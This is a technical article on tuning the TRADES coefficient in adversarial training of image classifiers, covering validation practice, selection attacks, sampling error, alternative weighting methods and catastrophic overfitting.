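Most users of TRADES skip the sweep and set β = 6, a value that comes from one sentence in the original paper. After their sweep, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the method is not very sensitive to the coefficient, that values from 1 to 10 give both high robustness and high accuracy, and that they would use "either 1 or 6" from then on. They didn't explain why they picked 6. Their sweep had stopped at 5, and their later CIFAR-10 experiments used the WRN-34-10, for which they reported only β = 1 and β = 6. The β = 6 model had the higher robust accuracy and produced their main result.

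The results depend on β more than "not very sensitive" suggests. Between β = 1 and β = 5, the ResNet-18's robust accuracy rose by 6.0 points and its clean accuracy fell by 5.3. Choosing β can matter as much as choosing the training method, since the seven methods that Sournac and colleagues tested with their basic data augmentation had AutoAttack accuracies between 50.35% and 56.18%, also a spread of about six points.

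Papers from 2026 still use the default. *SORA* sets β to 6 in all its TRADES experiments, citing the original recommendation. Sournac and colleagues use 6 for TRADES and two extensions of it, across two architectures and four kinds of data augmentation. They wanted to hold conditions equal, but using the same coefficient does not put different methods at equally good points on their trade-off curves. They also use β = 20 for two methods with a different divergence, where the coefficient has a different scale.

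Robey fixes the coefficient at 5, which he describes as consistent with the original implementation. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) sets it to 1, on the grounds that ordinary adversarial training has no comparable parameter and tuning β would give TRADES an unfair advantage. In the 2019 sweep, however, 1 gave the lowest robust accuracy of the whole numbers from 1 to 5, so a comparison that fixes β = 1 may make TRADES look less robust than it can be.

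Comparing whole curves avoids this problem because it can distinguish a better method from one that is only at a different point on the same curve. *MemLoss* (2025) proposes an addition to TRADES that reuses earlier adversarial examples. It varied β from 4 down to 1.5 for plain TRADES and plotted the results against those of the modified version, which was more robust at similar clean accuracy.

### Validation images and the grid

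In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) held out 5,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images for validation and attacked 1,024 of those to choose checkpoints. The figures in the 2019 sweep are test accuracies, so anyone who picks β from such a table and then reports that row's accuracy as the final result has used the test set for selection.

Generated images can leak information about the validation set. Some recent recipes enlarge the training set with images from a generative model trained on the original training images. If that model was trained on all 50,000, its training data included the images later held out for validation. Validation accuracy may then be too high, by an amount that varies between settings. The trainer should therefore hold out the validation images before training the generator or any classifier that labels or filters its output.

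A grid in which each value is about twice the last, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, suits the coefficient because raising it brings diminishing returns. In the 2019 sweep, raising β from 0.1 to 1 added 18 points of robust accuracy, and raising it from 1 to 5 added 6. Finer steps waste training runs until the trainer knows roughly where the best value lies. If the best value is at the end of the grid, the grid is too short. For example, Brooks and colleagues tried weights of 10, 15, 20 and 25 for a loss term that rewards a larger distance to the decision boundary, and the largest worked best.

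Training time limits how thorough the search can be. Sournac and colleagues measured about 435 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training images) for TRADES on a WRN-34-10 and trained for 200 epochs, which is about 24 hours per model. At that rate, four values of β with three seeds each would take about twelve days, run one after another on the same hardware. One way to save time is to run the whole grid with one seed, drop the values that clearly fail the requirement, and run extra seeds only for the rest. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) used two models per setting and decided when to stop training each one by running 40 steps of PGD on 1,024 held-out images.

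### The selection attack

A weak selection attack tends to favour a small β, because accuracy under a weak attack is close to clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attacked their two WRN-34-10 models in several ways, and the results show how much the choice of attack matters:

| Attack | Accuracy at β = 1 (%) | Accuracy at β = 6 (%) | Gain from the larger β |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.64 | 84.92 | −3.72 |
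| L-BFGS | 84.41 | 81.58 | −2.83 |
| DeepFool | 59.10 | 61.38 | 2.28 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.14 | 56.61 | 7.47 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 48.90 | 56.43 | 7.53 |

The attack based on L-BFGS, a general optimization method, ranks the models in the wrong order. DeepFool, which searches for a nearby decision boundary, ranks them correctly, but the difference it measures is less than a third of that measured with PGD. Choosing the coefficient with DeepFool would make β = 6 seem worthwhile only for p above 0.62, whereas the threshold with PGD is 0.33.

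Running PGD for longer hardly helps here. Fifty times as many steps lowered the accuracy at β = 6 by only 0.18 points. But AutoAttack lowered it to 53.08%, according to benchmark figures collected in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021). A stronger selection attack therefore needs other losses and search methods as well as more steps.

Differences of a few points in accuracy can change the choice. Pang and colleagues tried a training method that cuts the attack short in the early epochs. On a ResNet-18, it raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.52% but lowered accuracy by 0.93 points under PGD-10 and 1.91 points under AutoAttack. Training with the full attack is therefore worthwhile only when p exceeds 0.81 if robustness is measured with PGD-10, or 0.68 if it is measured with AutoAttack. For a task with p = 0.75, the two measurements lead to opposite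 decisions.

In the worst case, selecting a model by its accuracy under one attack yields a model with almost no robustness. Brooks and colleagues selected some of their models by accuracy under APGD-CE, an improved PGD that maximizes cross-entropy. One of these models, trained with a weight of 1,000 on the distance term, had 49.26% accuracy on the test images under APGD-CE but 0.13% under AutoAttack. A model trained with another method had only 33.52% under APGD-CE but kept 33.24% under AutoAttack. In TRADES, small values of β can similarly cause PGD to overestimate robustness.

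A practical compromise is to screen the whole grid with a short attack that includes at least one loss other than cross-entropy, then run AutoAttack on the validation images for the few remaining models. AutoAttack is then part of the selection, so the final test also needs other attacks.

### Larger models and generated images

Stronger recipes since 2021 combine larger networks with generated training images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* trained networks up to a WRN-70-16, with 267 million parameters, and labeled the added images for TRADES with a classifier trained on clean images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) keeps the TRADES loss and its coefficient but takes its added images from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. For one CIFAR-10 setting, it generated 500,000 images per class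 and kept the 100,000 in each class that a classifier scored highest, for a total of one million.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) replaces the KL divergence with a squared error and recommends a fairly small β. It gives results for β = 3 and β = 4 on a WRN-70-16 with a million generated images:

| Dataset | β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | The step from 3 to 4 pays if p exceeds |
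|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 89.01 | 63.35 | |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 88.57 | 63.74 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 65.56 | 33.05 | |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 63.99 | 33.65 | 0.72 |

The same step in β lowers clean accuracy by 0.44 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.57 points on CIFAR-100. With p = 0.6, β = 4 is the better choice on CIFAR-10 and β = 3 is better on CIFAR-100, although the network, loss and number of generated images are the same.

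A 2021 model of the same size, also trained with a million generated images, had 86.94% clean and 63.58% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The squared-error model with β = 4 is better on both measures, so it did not simply trade one kind of accuracy for the other. This comparison does not show that 4 is a better coefficient than 6 for ordinary TRADES, because the loss, the batch size and the length of training also changed.

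The best weight also varies between datasets in other kinds of adversarial training. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) trains against several attacks at once and uses its own parameter to balance clean and robust performance. A value of 8/9 worked well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 the robustness gains levelled off above that value. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, larger values still improved robustness with little loss of clean accuracy.

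### Batch size, learning rate, weight decay and ε

Other training settings can change clean and robust accuracy by as much as β does. Pang and colleagues varied these settings one or two at a time on CIFAR-10. Most of their experiments used PGD training, which has no β, so they show how much a setting can change accuracy but not how it changes the best β. Measuring that directly would require a new sweep of β at every setting.

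The effect of batch size on robustness depends on the learning rate. The batch size is the number of images in each weight update, and the learning rate sets the size of the update. On a WRN-34-10, increasing the batch from 128 to 512 at a fixed learning rate of 0.1 barely changed clean accuracy (from 86.07% to 86.29%) but cut PGD-10 accuracy from 56.60% to 50.17%. When Pang and colleagues also multiplied the learning rate by four, PGD-10 accuracy rose back to 55.49%. A trainer who enlarged the batch without raising the learning rate might respond to the lost robustness by raising β, and would lose clean accuracy when a higher learning rate could have recovered most of the robustness.

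Weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at every update, had an even larger effect. The original TRADES code used 0.0002. On the same architecture with PGD training, the results were:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased AutoAttack accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.07 points. In the 2019 sweep, raising β enough to gain 3.5 points under PGD-20 lowered clean accuracy by 1.79 points. With TRADES, the effect of weight decay is smaller but in the same direction. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* retrained the WRN-34-10 at the original β with the larger weight decay, which raised clean accuracy from 84.92% to about 85.5% and AutoAttack accuracy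 from 53.08% to about 54%.

These results suggest setting the batch size, learning rate and weight decay to values that work well for adversarial training before sweeping β, and repeating at least part of the sweep if any of them changes later. If the task requires a minimum robust accuracy, a change that improves robustness will probably allow a smaller β, which keeps more clean accuracy. If the task requires a minimum clean accuracy, a change that raises clean accuracy will probably allow a larger β.

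The threat model fixes the ε used in testing, but the trainer may use a larger one in training. This can increase robustness, but it may lower clean accuracy by much more than it raises robust accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* compares two versions of ReBAT, another adversarial training method, on a small residual network. One version raises the training ε to 10/255 partway through. At the best checkpoint, this lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57% and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 50.91%. That trade-off is worthwhile only when p exceeds 0.96. TRADES may respond differently, but a trainer who changes the training ε should expect to need a new sweep.

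### Sampling error and variation between seeds

Many of the differences in accuracy between neighbouring values of β are smaller than the measurement uncertainty. The standard error of an accuracy measured on n randomly drawn images is √(A(1 − A)/n), where A is the model's true accuracy. Near 50% accuracy, it is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images, 0.7 for 5,000 and 1.6 for 1,000. The 95% range extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a measured robust accuracy of 50% on 1,000 validation images is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 47% to 53%. That range is as wide as the difference between β = 1 and β = 5 in the 2019 sweep.

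Comparing models on the same images reduces the standard error of the difference between them, because an image that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. The standard error depends mainly on the share of images that exactly one model gets right. If this share is 10% and the models differ by one point, the standard error is about 1.0 point with 1,000 images, 0.45 with 5,000 and 0.3 with 10,000. Treating the two measurements as independent would give 2.2 points for 1,000 images. The trainer should therefore save the result for every image as well as the totals. Even with this paired comparison, 1,000 images cannot distinguish β = 4 from β = 5.

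Sampling error also matters when a task sets a minimum accuracy. At β = 2, the ResNet-18 had 85.22% clean accuracy on 10,000 test images, with a standard error of about 0.36 percentage points. If the true accuracy must be at least 85%, this result is too close to the minimum to be safe, and the trainer should choose a smaller β or improve the recipe.

Random seeds are a separate source of error. They determine the initial weights and the order of the training images, so two runs with different seeds give different models. More test images do not remove this variation. The sampling error also remains when more seeds are run, since every model is tested on the same images. Zhang and colleagues reported a spread for each figure in their sweep. For robust accuracy, it was 0.19 points at β = 4 and 0.33 at β = 5. If these are standard deviations between runs, the difference between one run at each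 value has a standard deviation of 0.38, almost the same as the measured gain of 0.39. The loss in clean accuracy, 1.18 points, is about five times its standard deviation. Raising β from 4 to 5 therefore clearly lowers clean accuracy, but the gain in robust accuracy might be close to zero. Moving the gain up or down by as much as one standard deviation changes the threshold for p from 0.75 to anything between 0.61 and 0.99.

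The spread between seeds can also be much larger than usual in one particular setting. Sournac and colleagues trained every model with three seeds. With basic data augmentation, TRADES had a mean AutoAttack accuracy of 52.92% with a standard deviation of 0.35. With AugMix, which combines several altered versions of each image, the mean was 47.71% and the standard deviation was 7.76. Two runs near 52% and one near 39% would produce roughly these AugMix figures. Someone who trained with only one seed could have seen either result and drawn the wrong conclusion about β. The results for individual seeds are worth reporting along with the mean, because this kind of failure isn't visible in the mean alone.

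### Making the choice and testing it

Once the curve is drawn with its error ranges, several values of β will often meet the requirement about equally well. The measurements cannot distinguish them, so the trainer can choose between them on other grounds, such as a smaller spread between seeds or a safer distance from a floor. Before the final test, the trainer also has to decide which trained model to use, because picking the best seed on the test images is also selection.

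The highest validation score is usually too high, because choosing the top score favors models whose measurement errors happened to raise their scores. Suppose five models have the same true robust accuracy and their measurements have independent standard errors of 1.6 points. The highest of the five scores will be about 1.8 points above the truth on average. Using the same validation images for every model makes the errors less independent, which reduces this bias but does not eliminate it.

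The final test on unused images removes this bias. But if the chosen model falls below an accuracy floor in that test and the trainer tries the next β on the same images, those images become validation data. A trainer who expects to need a second attempt can split the test set in advance and reserve half for it. Each half of the CIFAR-10 test set has 5,000 images, which raises the standard error near 50% accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

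## Alternatives to one fixed coefficient

A sweep of β requires one training run per value, and the chosen value then applies to every image throughout training and use. Some methods change β during training, set it separately for each image, or leave the choice until someone uses the model. Others combine a clean model with a robust one. All of these methods have their own settings to tune, so it is easy to end up comparing a well-tuned new method with an untuned TRADES.

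### Changing β during training

A schedule changes β during training. Starting with a low β lets the network learn to classify ordinary images before the robustness term dominates the loss. The schedule adds no computing time, but someone has to choose β's first value, its last value and how fast it changes.

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raised β gradually from 1 to 6 and used FGSM with a budget of 3/255 to find the perturbations. They were comparing supervised and reinforcement learning, and all their adversarially trained models used the same schedule, so their results can't show whether it is better than a fixed β. If β rises linearly from 1 to 6, it averages 3.5, and the finished model may resemble one trained at a fixed value somewhere in that range. Only a comparison with several fixed values could rule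 this out.

### Weighting examples by how vulnerable they are

TRADES gives the KL term the same coefficient on every image. MART, a method from 2020, and ARoW, which Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, proposed, vary it with the model's current predictions. Let q be the probability that the model gives the true class on the clean image, q′ the probability on the attacked image, and w the method's own weight. The losses for one image are

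MART: BCE( f(x′), y ) + w · (1 − q) · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

ARoW: CE_smooth( f(x), y ) + 2w · (1 − q′) · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

BCE is cross-entropy on the attacked image plus a penalty on the most probable wrong class. CE_smooth is cross-entropy on the clean image with label smoothing, which divides part of the true class's target probability equally among the other classes. For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues used a target of 0.82 for the true class and 0.02 for each of the other nine.

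The two methods weight the KL term very differently when the model is confident on the clean image but not on the attacked one. Suppose q is 0.9 and q′ is 0.3. With the weights that Yang and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 (5 for MART and 3 for ARoW), the coefficient on the KL term is 0.5 in MART and 4.2 in ARoW. MART still trains on this image through its first term, but it concentrates the KL penalty on images on which the model has low confidence even without an attack.

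ARoW's weighting comes from a bound on the boundary error. An image counts towards this error if the attack changes the prediction and the new prediction is wrong. When the prediction is wrong, the true class has a probability q′ of at most 1/2, so 2(1 − q′) is at least 1. ARoW uses 2(1 − q′) for the second condition and the KL divergence for the first. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the KL divergence is not an upper bound on a changed prediction, so the training loss is not guaranteed to bound the boundary error. TRADES has the same gap with many classes.

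Neither method needs extra attack steps, because q and q′ come from predictions that training already computes. The weighting also seems to work as intended. Yang and colleagues grouped the CIFAR-10 test images by how well a PGD-trained network withstood attacks on them, then counted how many in each group were still classified correctly under PGD-10 by networks trained with TRADES and with ARoW. The ARoW total was 166 images higher, and only 5 of these came from the most robust group, which contained more than half of the correctly classified images.

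MART has not done well under stronger attacks. On a WRN-34-10, Yang and colleagues found that MART was more robust than TRADES under PGD-20 (57.84% vs. 56.79%) but less robust under AutoAttack (51.84% vs. 54.31%). Its clean accuracy was also lower (83.17% vs. 85.86%). Yang and colleagues then reversed MART's weighting, using q instead of 1 − q, in a loss that otherwise resembled ARoW's. This gave 88.53% clean accuracy and at most 54.79% under AutoAttack, both better than MART's results.

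*MemLoss* applies ARoW's kind of weighting to old perturbations. It keeps the full TRADES loss and adds

β′ · (1 − q″) · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x″) )

where x″ is the adversarial example that training found for the same image in the previous epoch, and q″ is the current probability of the true class on it. The aim is to stop the network from becoming vulnerable again to perturbations it has already learned to resist. The method has to store a second copy of the training set, about 0.6 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 at four bytes per value, and to pass one more set of images through the network at each update. It needs no new attack.

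### Training separate clean and robust learners

Generalist trains two networks of the same design side by side and averages their weights. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, extend a version that they first published in 2023. After setting the networks' starting weights, the method repeats these steps:

1. Update the robust learner, with weights θ₁, on adversarial examples.
2. Update the clean learner, with weights θ₂, on the unmodified images.
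3. Move the global learner's weights slightly towards the mixture: θ_g ← 0.999·θ_g + 0.001·(γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂).
4. Once training has passed a set starting point, copy θ_g back into both learners at regular intervals.

The mixing ratio γ takes over the role of β. The global learner is a moving average over roughly the last thousand updates, or about two and a half epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. Copying its weights back keeps the two learners' weights similar, which is necessary because averaging two networks with very different weights usually produces one that performs badly. The first copy is delayed because mixing poorly trained learners early on could harm the training of both.

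Each learner can have its own optimizer, learning rate and data augmentation, which is impossible when one network minimizes a combined loss. The clean learner adds only one ordinary gradient computation per batch to the ten or so that the attack already needs. Training holds three sets of weights in memory, but the finished model is a single network of the usual size. Wang and colleagues prove that averaging lowers the expected error if the learners are well trained, and they report a better trade-off than earlier methods using plain cross-entropy. The trainer must still choose γ, the starting point and the copying interval.

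*Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) uses a single network whose weights change with the input to keep clean and robust behaviour separate. The method's loss still has a coefficient that needs tuning. The paper sets it to 3 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because higher values made performance fluctuate and lower values reduced accuracy on both clean and adversarial examples.

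### Setting the coefficient at the time of use

Once-for-all adversarial training makes the coefficient an input to the network, so that the user can change it without retraining. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, start from the loss

(1 − s) · L_clean + s · L_adv

where both terms are cross-entropy with the true label and s lies between 0 and 1. For every training image they draw s at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, use it in the loss, and also feed it to the network. Small additional networks turn s into a scale and a shift for each channel of each layer, so the same weights can behave differently at different settings.

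On SVHN, changing s from 1 to 0.1 in the first version had almost no effect. Accuracy under attack stayed between 61.81% and 62.62%, and clean accuracy stayed below 94%. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs using their running mean and variance. These statistics differed greatly between ordinary training (s = 0) and training with any s above 0. They therefore gave the network two sets of normalization layers, one for s = 0 and one shared by all other values.

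With this change, a single SVHN model could move from 94.43% clean accuracy and 62.16% accuracy under seven-step PGD to 97.07% and 37.32%. By the equal-cost test, the more robust setting is better once attackers perturb more than about 10% of inputs. A system whose exposure to attack varies could switch between the two settings. The model also worked at values of s not used in training, such as 0.15 and 0.7.

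Wang and colleagues report about 1.7% additional arithmetic for a version that can also change its width. *Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (2023) argues, however, that such methods need more computation and storage than a standard model and often respond more slowly.

### Mixing two models at inference

A user can also leave both models as they are and average their answers. If g is an ordinary classifier and h a robust one, the mixed probability of each class is

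(1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x)

*MixedNUTS* (2024), which mixes existing classifiers nonlinearly without further training, gives the robust model a weight α between 1/2 and 1. The lower limit comes from the worst case, in which an attack makes the ordinary model assign probability 1 to a wrong class. The mixture is then right only if the robust model's probability for the true class exceeds its probability for that wrong class by more than (1 − α)/α. This margin is 1/3 at α = 0.75, but at α = 1/2 it is 1, which a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed.

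The same threshold governs the gain on clean images. When the robust model is wrong and the ordinary model is certain of the right answer, the mixture corrects the mistake if the robust model preferred the wrong class by less than (1 − α)/α. For example, if the robust model gives the wrong class 0.45 and the true class 0.25, a mixture with α = 0.75 gives them 0.34 and 0.44. But under attack, if the robust model favours the true class by 0.45 to 0.25 and the ordinary model is certain of the other class, the mixture gets the answer wrong in the same way.

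Mixing therefore helps most when the robust model has high confidence in its correct answers under attack and low confidence in its mistakes on clean images. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) also identifies the robust model's confidence as the main source of the improvement it measured. It proves that if the robust model has a certified guarantee, the mixture can have one too, within a radius given by a formula.

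*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) uses a third network, adapted from a detector of adversarial inputs, to set α for each image. The mixture can then rely more on the ordinary model when an image looks clean. Every prediction requires running all three networks, and an attacker who knows the design can try to fool them all at once.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

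A single TRADES model at β = 6 may only be at a different point on the same trade-off curve as the model it is compared with. A fair test therefore varies both methods' weights and compares their robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy. Using equal coefficients does not ensure a fair comparison. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) proposes training with weaker perturbations and, for fairness, uses β = 1 and β = 6 both with and without the change. But weaker perturbations produce a smaller divergence, so the same β can put the two versions at different points on their curves.

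ARoW is a good example, because Yang and colleagues published a sweep of its weight beside a single TRADES model. All the models are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10:

| Method and weight | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 82.41 | 52.68 | 49.63 |
| ARoW, w = 2.5 | 85.30 | 53.80 | 49.66 |
| ARoW, w = 3 | 84.65 | 54.23 | 50.11 |
| ARoW, w = 3.5 | 83.86 | 54.13 | 50.15 |
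| ARoW, w = 4 | 83.73 | 54.20 | 50.55 |
| ARoW, w = 4.5 | 82.97 | 54.69 | 50.83 |
| ARoW, w = 5 | 82.53 | 55.08 | 51.33 |

ARoW appears to improve clean accuracy by 2.89 points with no change in robustness if we compare only the first two rows, and to improve robustness by 1.70 points at almost the same clean accuracy if we compare only the first and last. The first result is more doubtful because, at w = 2.5, ARoW's coefficient on the KL term can never exceed 5, so every image gets a smaller coefficient than TRADES gives it at β = 6. That difference alone should raise clean accuracy somewhat.

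The comparison is missing TRADES models with β below 6, but the 2019 sweep gives a rough idea of how they would perform. In that sweep, reducing β from 5 enough to gain 2.89 points of clean accuracy lowers accuracy under PGD-20 by about 1.8 points. If TRADES behaves similarly here, ARoW is a little under two points more robust at equal clean accuracy, at both ends of ARoW's range. This estimate relies on results from an older training recipe and a weaker attack, so it can't replace the missing runs.

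Yang and colleagues did vary the weights of both methods on the larger WRN-34-10. ARoW's trade-off curve lay above that of TRADES throughout, under both PGD-20 and AutoAttack, so its advantage does not come only from choosing a different point on the TRADES curve.

Whether the weighting causes all of this advantage is less clear, because the training recipes also differed. ARoW used label smoothing and the main TRADES model did not. Both used weight averaging, which takes the mean of the network's weights over the later part of training. Further runs on the WRN-34-10, with β = 6 and w = 3, separate these effects:

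| Recipe | TRADES: clean / AutoAttack (%) | ARoW: clean / AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, smoothing for ARoW only | 85.86 / 54.31 | 87.65 / 55.15 |
| Averaging, smoothing for both | 86.33 / 54.66 | 87.65 / 55.15 |
| Averaging, smoothing for neither | 85.86 / 54.31 | 86.83 / 55.01 |
| No averaging, smoothing for ARoW only | 85.48 / 53.16 | 87.60 / 52.95 |

Adding label smoothing to TRADES reduces ARoW's lead in robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.84 points to 0.49. Without weight averaging, ARoW has 0.21 points less robust accuracy than TRADES but 2.12 points more clean accuracy, so both methods could lie on the same trade-off curve. On the 2019 slope, TRADES would lose about one point of robust accuracy for the same gain in clean accuracy, which would leave ARoW ahead by less than a point. Only a coefficient sweep without weight averaging could confirm this.

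The tuning was also unequal. Yang and colleagues used weights of 3, 4, 3 and 6 for ARoW across four datasets, but kept β = 6 for TRADES on all of them. They also chose each model's checkpoint by its PGD-10 accuracy on the test images, which raises every method's score by an unknown amount.

Equal tuning effort is harder to arrange when a method adds a second weight. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) keeps the TRADES loss and adds a term that rewards a wide gap between the true class's probability and the others. Trying every combination of four values for each weight takes sixteen runs. TRADES should also get about sixteen runs, which the trainer could use to search a finer grid of β, tune weight decay or test more seeds.

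### Which gains hold up

The gain from *MemLoss* survives a comparison of curves on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The new method's curve, with β′ fixed at 2 and β between 2.5 and 5, lay above the TRADES curve. The discussion of the curves does not name the attack, but the paper's main results use AutoAttack:

| Dataset | TRADES: clean / AutoAttack (%) | With MemLoss: clean / AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
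| CIFAR-10 | 82.85 / 48.84 | 83.08 / 49.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.26 / 21.98 | 56.81 / 24.24 |
| SVHN | 90.49 / 49.65 | 90.10 / 51.58 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 is small compared with the effect of the training recipe. Yang and colleagues' TRADES model, also a ResNet-18 but trained with β = 6, reached 49.63% under AutoAttack, within 0.2 points of the MemLoss result. The improvement on CIFAR-100 is larger on both measures, but the paper reports only one setting of each method on that dataset.

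The MemLoss results for larger ℓ∞ perturbations show how a single baseline can mislead. At a budget of 12/255, MemLoss reached 76.34% clean accuracy and 33.10% robust accuracy, compared with 73.35% and 32.77% for TRADES. But MemLoss used β = 2.5, while TRADES used β = 6. Since β = 6 weighs more heavily at this budget than at 8/255, TRADES with a smaller β might have recovered much of the lost clean accuracy. The paper doesn't include a curve of TRADES results across β values at this budget.

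*Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (2023) makes the strongest case for a gain that TRADES can't match. Its method trains the network to treat the adversarial examples of each class as a separate class. The paper varied the weight on robustness between 0.1 and 8 for this method and for TRADES, and evaluated both with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. TRADES could not reach the new method's clean accuracy without losing almost all its robustness. However, the new method's clean accuracy changed little over the whole range, so its weight gives much less control over clean accuracy than β does in TRADES.

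On CIFAR-10, MART has lower clean accuracy and lower AutoAttack accuracy than TRADES, both in Yang and colleagues' WRN-34-10 results and in the ResNet-18 results of *MemLoss*, so no trade-off curve is needed to reject it there. On CIFAR-100, MART was slightly more robust in both papers, by 0.6 and 0.8 points, but its clean accuracy was 2.5 and 4 points lower. Increasing β in TRADES might produce the same trade-off.

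Wang and colleagues make a more modest claim for once-for-all training, that one adjustable model can match many separately trained ones. They tested it against a full curve of PGD-trained models and found it close to that curve or better. They did not compare it with a TRADES curve. Their attacks were FGSM, FGSM with momentum, and PGD with up to 20 steps, so its advantage under AutoAttack is unknown.

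The matching experiment for Generalist compares a sweep of γ with a sweep of β. A mixed classifier needs a slightly different test because its robust network may be a TRADES model. If that model was trained at β = 6, either lowering α or retraining with a smaller β raises clean accuracy. Mixing is worth running two networks for only if it loses less robustness than retraining does for the same gain in clean accuracy.

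## How a model comes to fit the attack it was trained on

A model can score well under one attack because it resists the permitted perturbations, or only because the attack misses the ones that would fool it. Four faults can produce a robustness score that later proves too high, and they need different remedies. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on a one-step attack learns to resist that attack and few others. In gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist, but attacks that follow the gradient have trouble finding them. In robust overfitting, the model overfits to the training images and becomes less robust to every attack. Finally, a trainer who compares many settings using a single attack tends to select the ones on which that attack fails.

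### Catastrophic overfitting

Each update in PGD-10 training takes eleven gradient computations, ten for the attack and one for the weights. Training on FGSM takes two, which makes it attractive for large networks. But FGSM always moves every pixel value by the full budget, so it tests only one point at the edge of the permitted set. A network can learn to classify that point correctly and remain vulnerable at points between it and the original image.

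The first symptom researchers noticed was label leaking, in which a network classifies adversarial examples more accurately than unmodified images. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found it in ImageNet classifiers trained partly on FGSM examples. FGSM computes its gradient from the true label, so the perturbation carries information about the label, and one step is simple enough for a network to recognize the pattern. They recommended attacks that do not use the true label. Mądry and colleagues saw the same effect on CIFAR-10, where their wide network, trained on FGSM examples, had an accuracy of 90.3% on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

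*Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) described the sudden form of this failure, in which accuracy under PGD collapses while accuracy under FGSM rises. Its remedy, RS-FGSM, starts the single step from a random point within the budget. A later variant, N-FGSM, uses stronger noise and does not clip the result back to the budget.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, compared these methods and their own, adaptive ℓp-FGSM, on a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack in percent, averaged over three seeds:

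| Budget | FGSM | RS-FGSM | N-FGSM | Adaptive ℓp-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.86 / 61.58 | 86.58 / 54.85 | 86.34 / 59.81 | 85.71 / 62.12 |
| 8/255 | 84.89 / 0.00 | 80.14 / 35.77 | 74.73 / 41.65 | 79.81 / 42.43 |
| 12/255 | 80.23 / 0.00 | 61.65 / 0.00 | 62.56 / 30.17 | 71.12 / 32.13 |
| 16/255 | 74.61 / 0.00 | 69.20 / 0.00 | 52.89 / 22.50 | 58.43 / 25.89 |

Plain FGSM training works well at 4/255, where it beats both noise-based methods, but at 8/255 it leaves the network with no robustness. Clean accuracy does not reveal this failure, since the FGSM network has the highest clean accuracy in every row. Someone who looked only at clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack could easily prefer the network with no robustness.

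The budget at which the collapse occurs depends on the data and the training run. On SVHN, RS-FGSM had 71.25% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack at 4/255, but 0.00% at 6/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its accuracy under the same attack is 0.00% in another table of the same paper, although the AutoAttack result above is 35.77%. AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, so the two figures almost certainly come from different training runs. A random start therefore does not reliably prevent the collapse at this budget.

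Detecting the collapse takes little compute. Rice and colleagues note that a stronger attack reveals it even on the training images, so a trainer can occasionally run PGD on one training batch and compare the accuracy with that under FGSM. If the two diverge, the trainer can go back to an earlier checkpoint and change the attack. Continuing with the same single-step attack rarely helps, because most such methods cannot recover once accuracy under PGD has dropped.

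### What triggers the collapse

*SORA* gives one of several recent explanations, attributing the problem to the fixed step size used in training. It tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of many sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, so the network was vulnerable to a small change and resisted a larger one in the same direction. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting.

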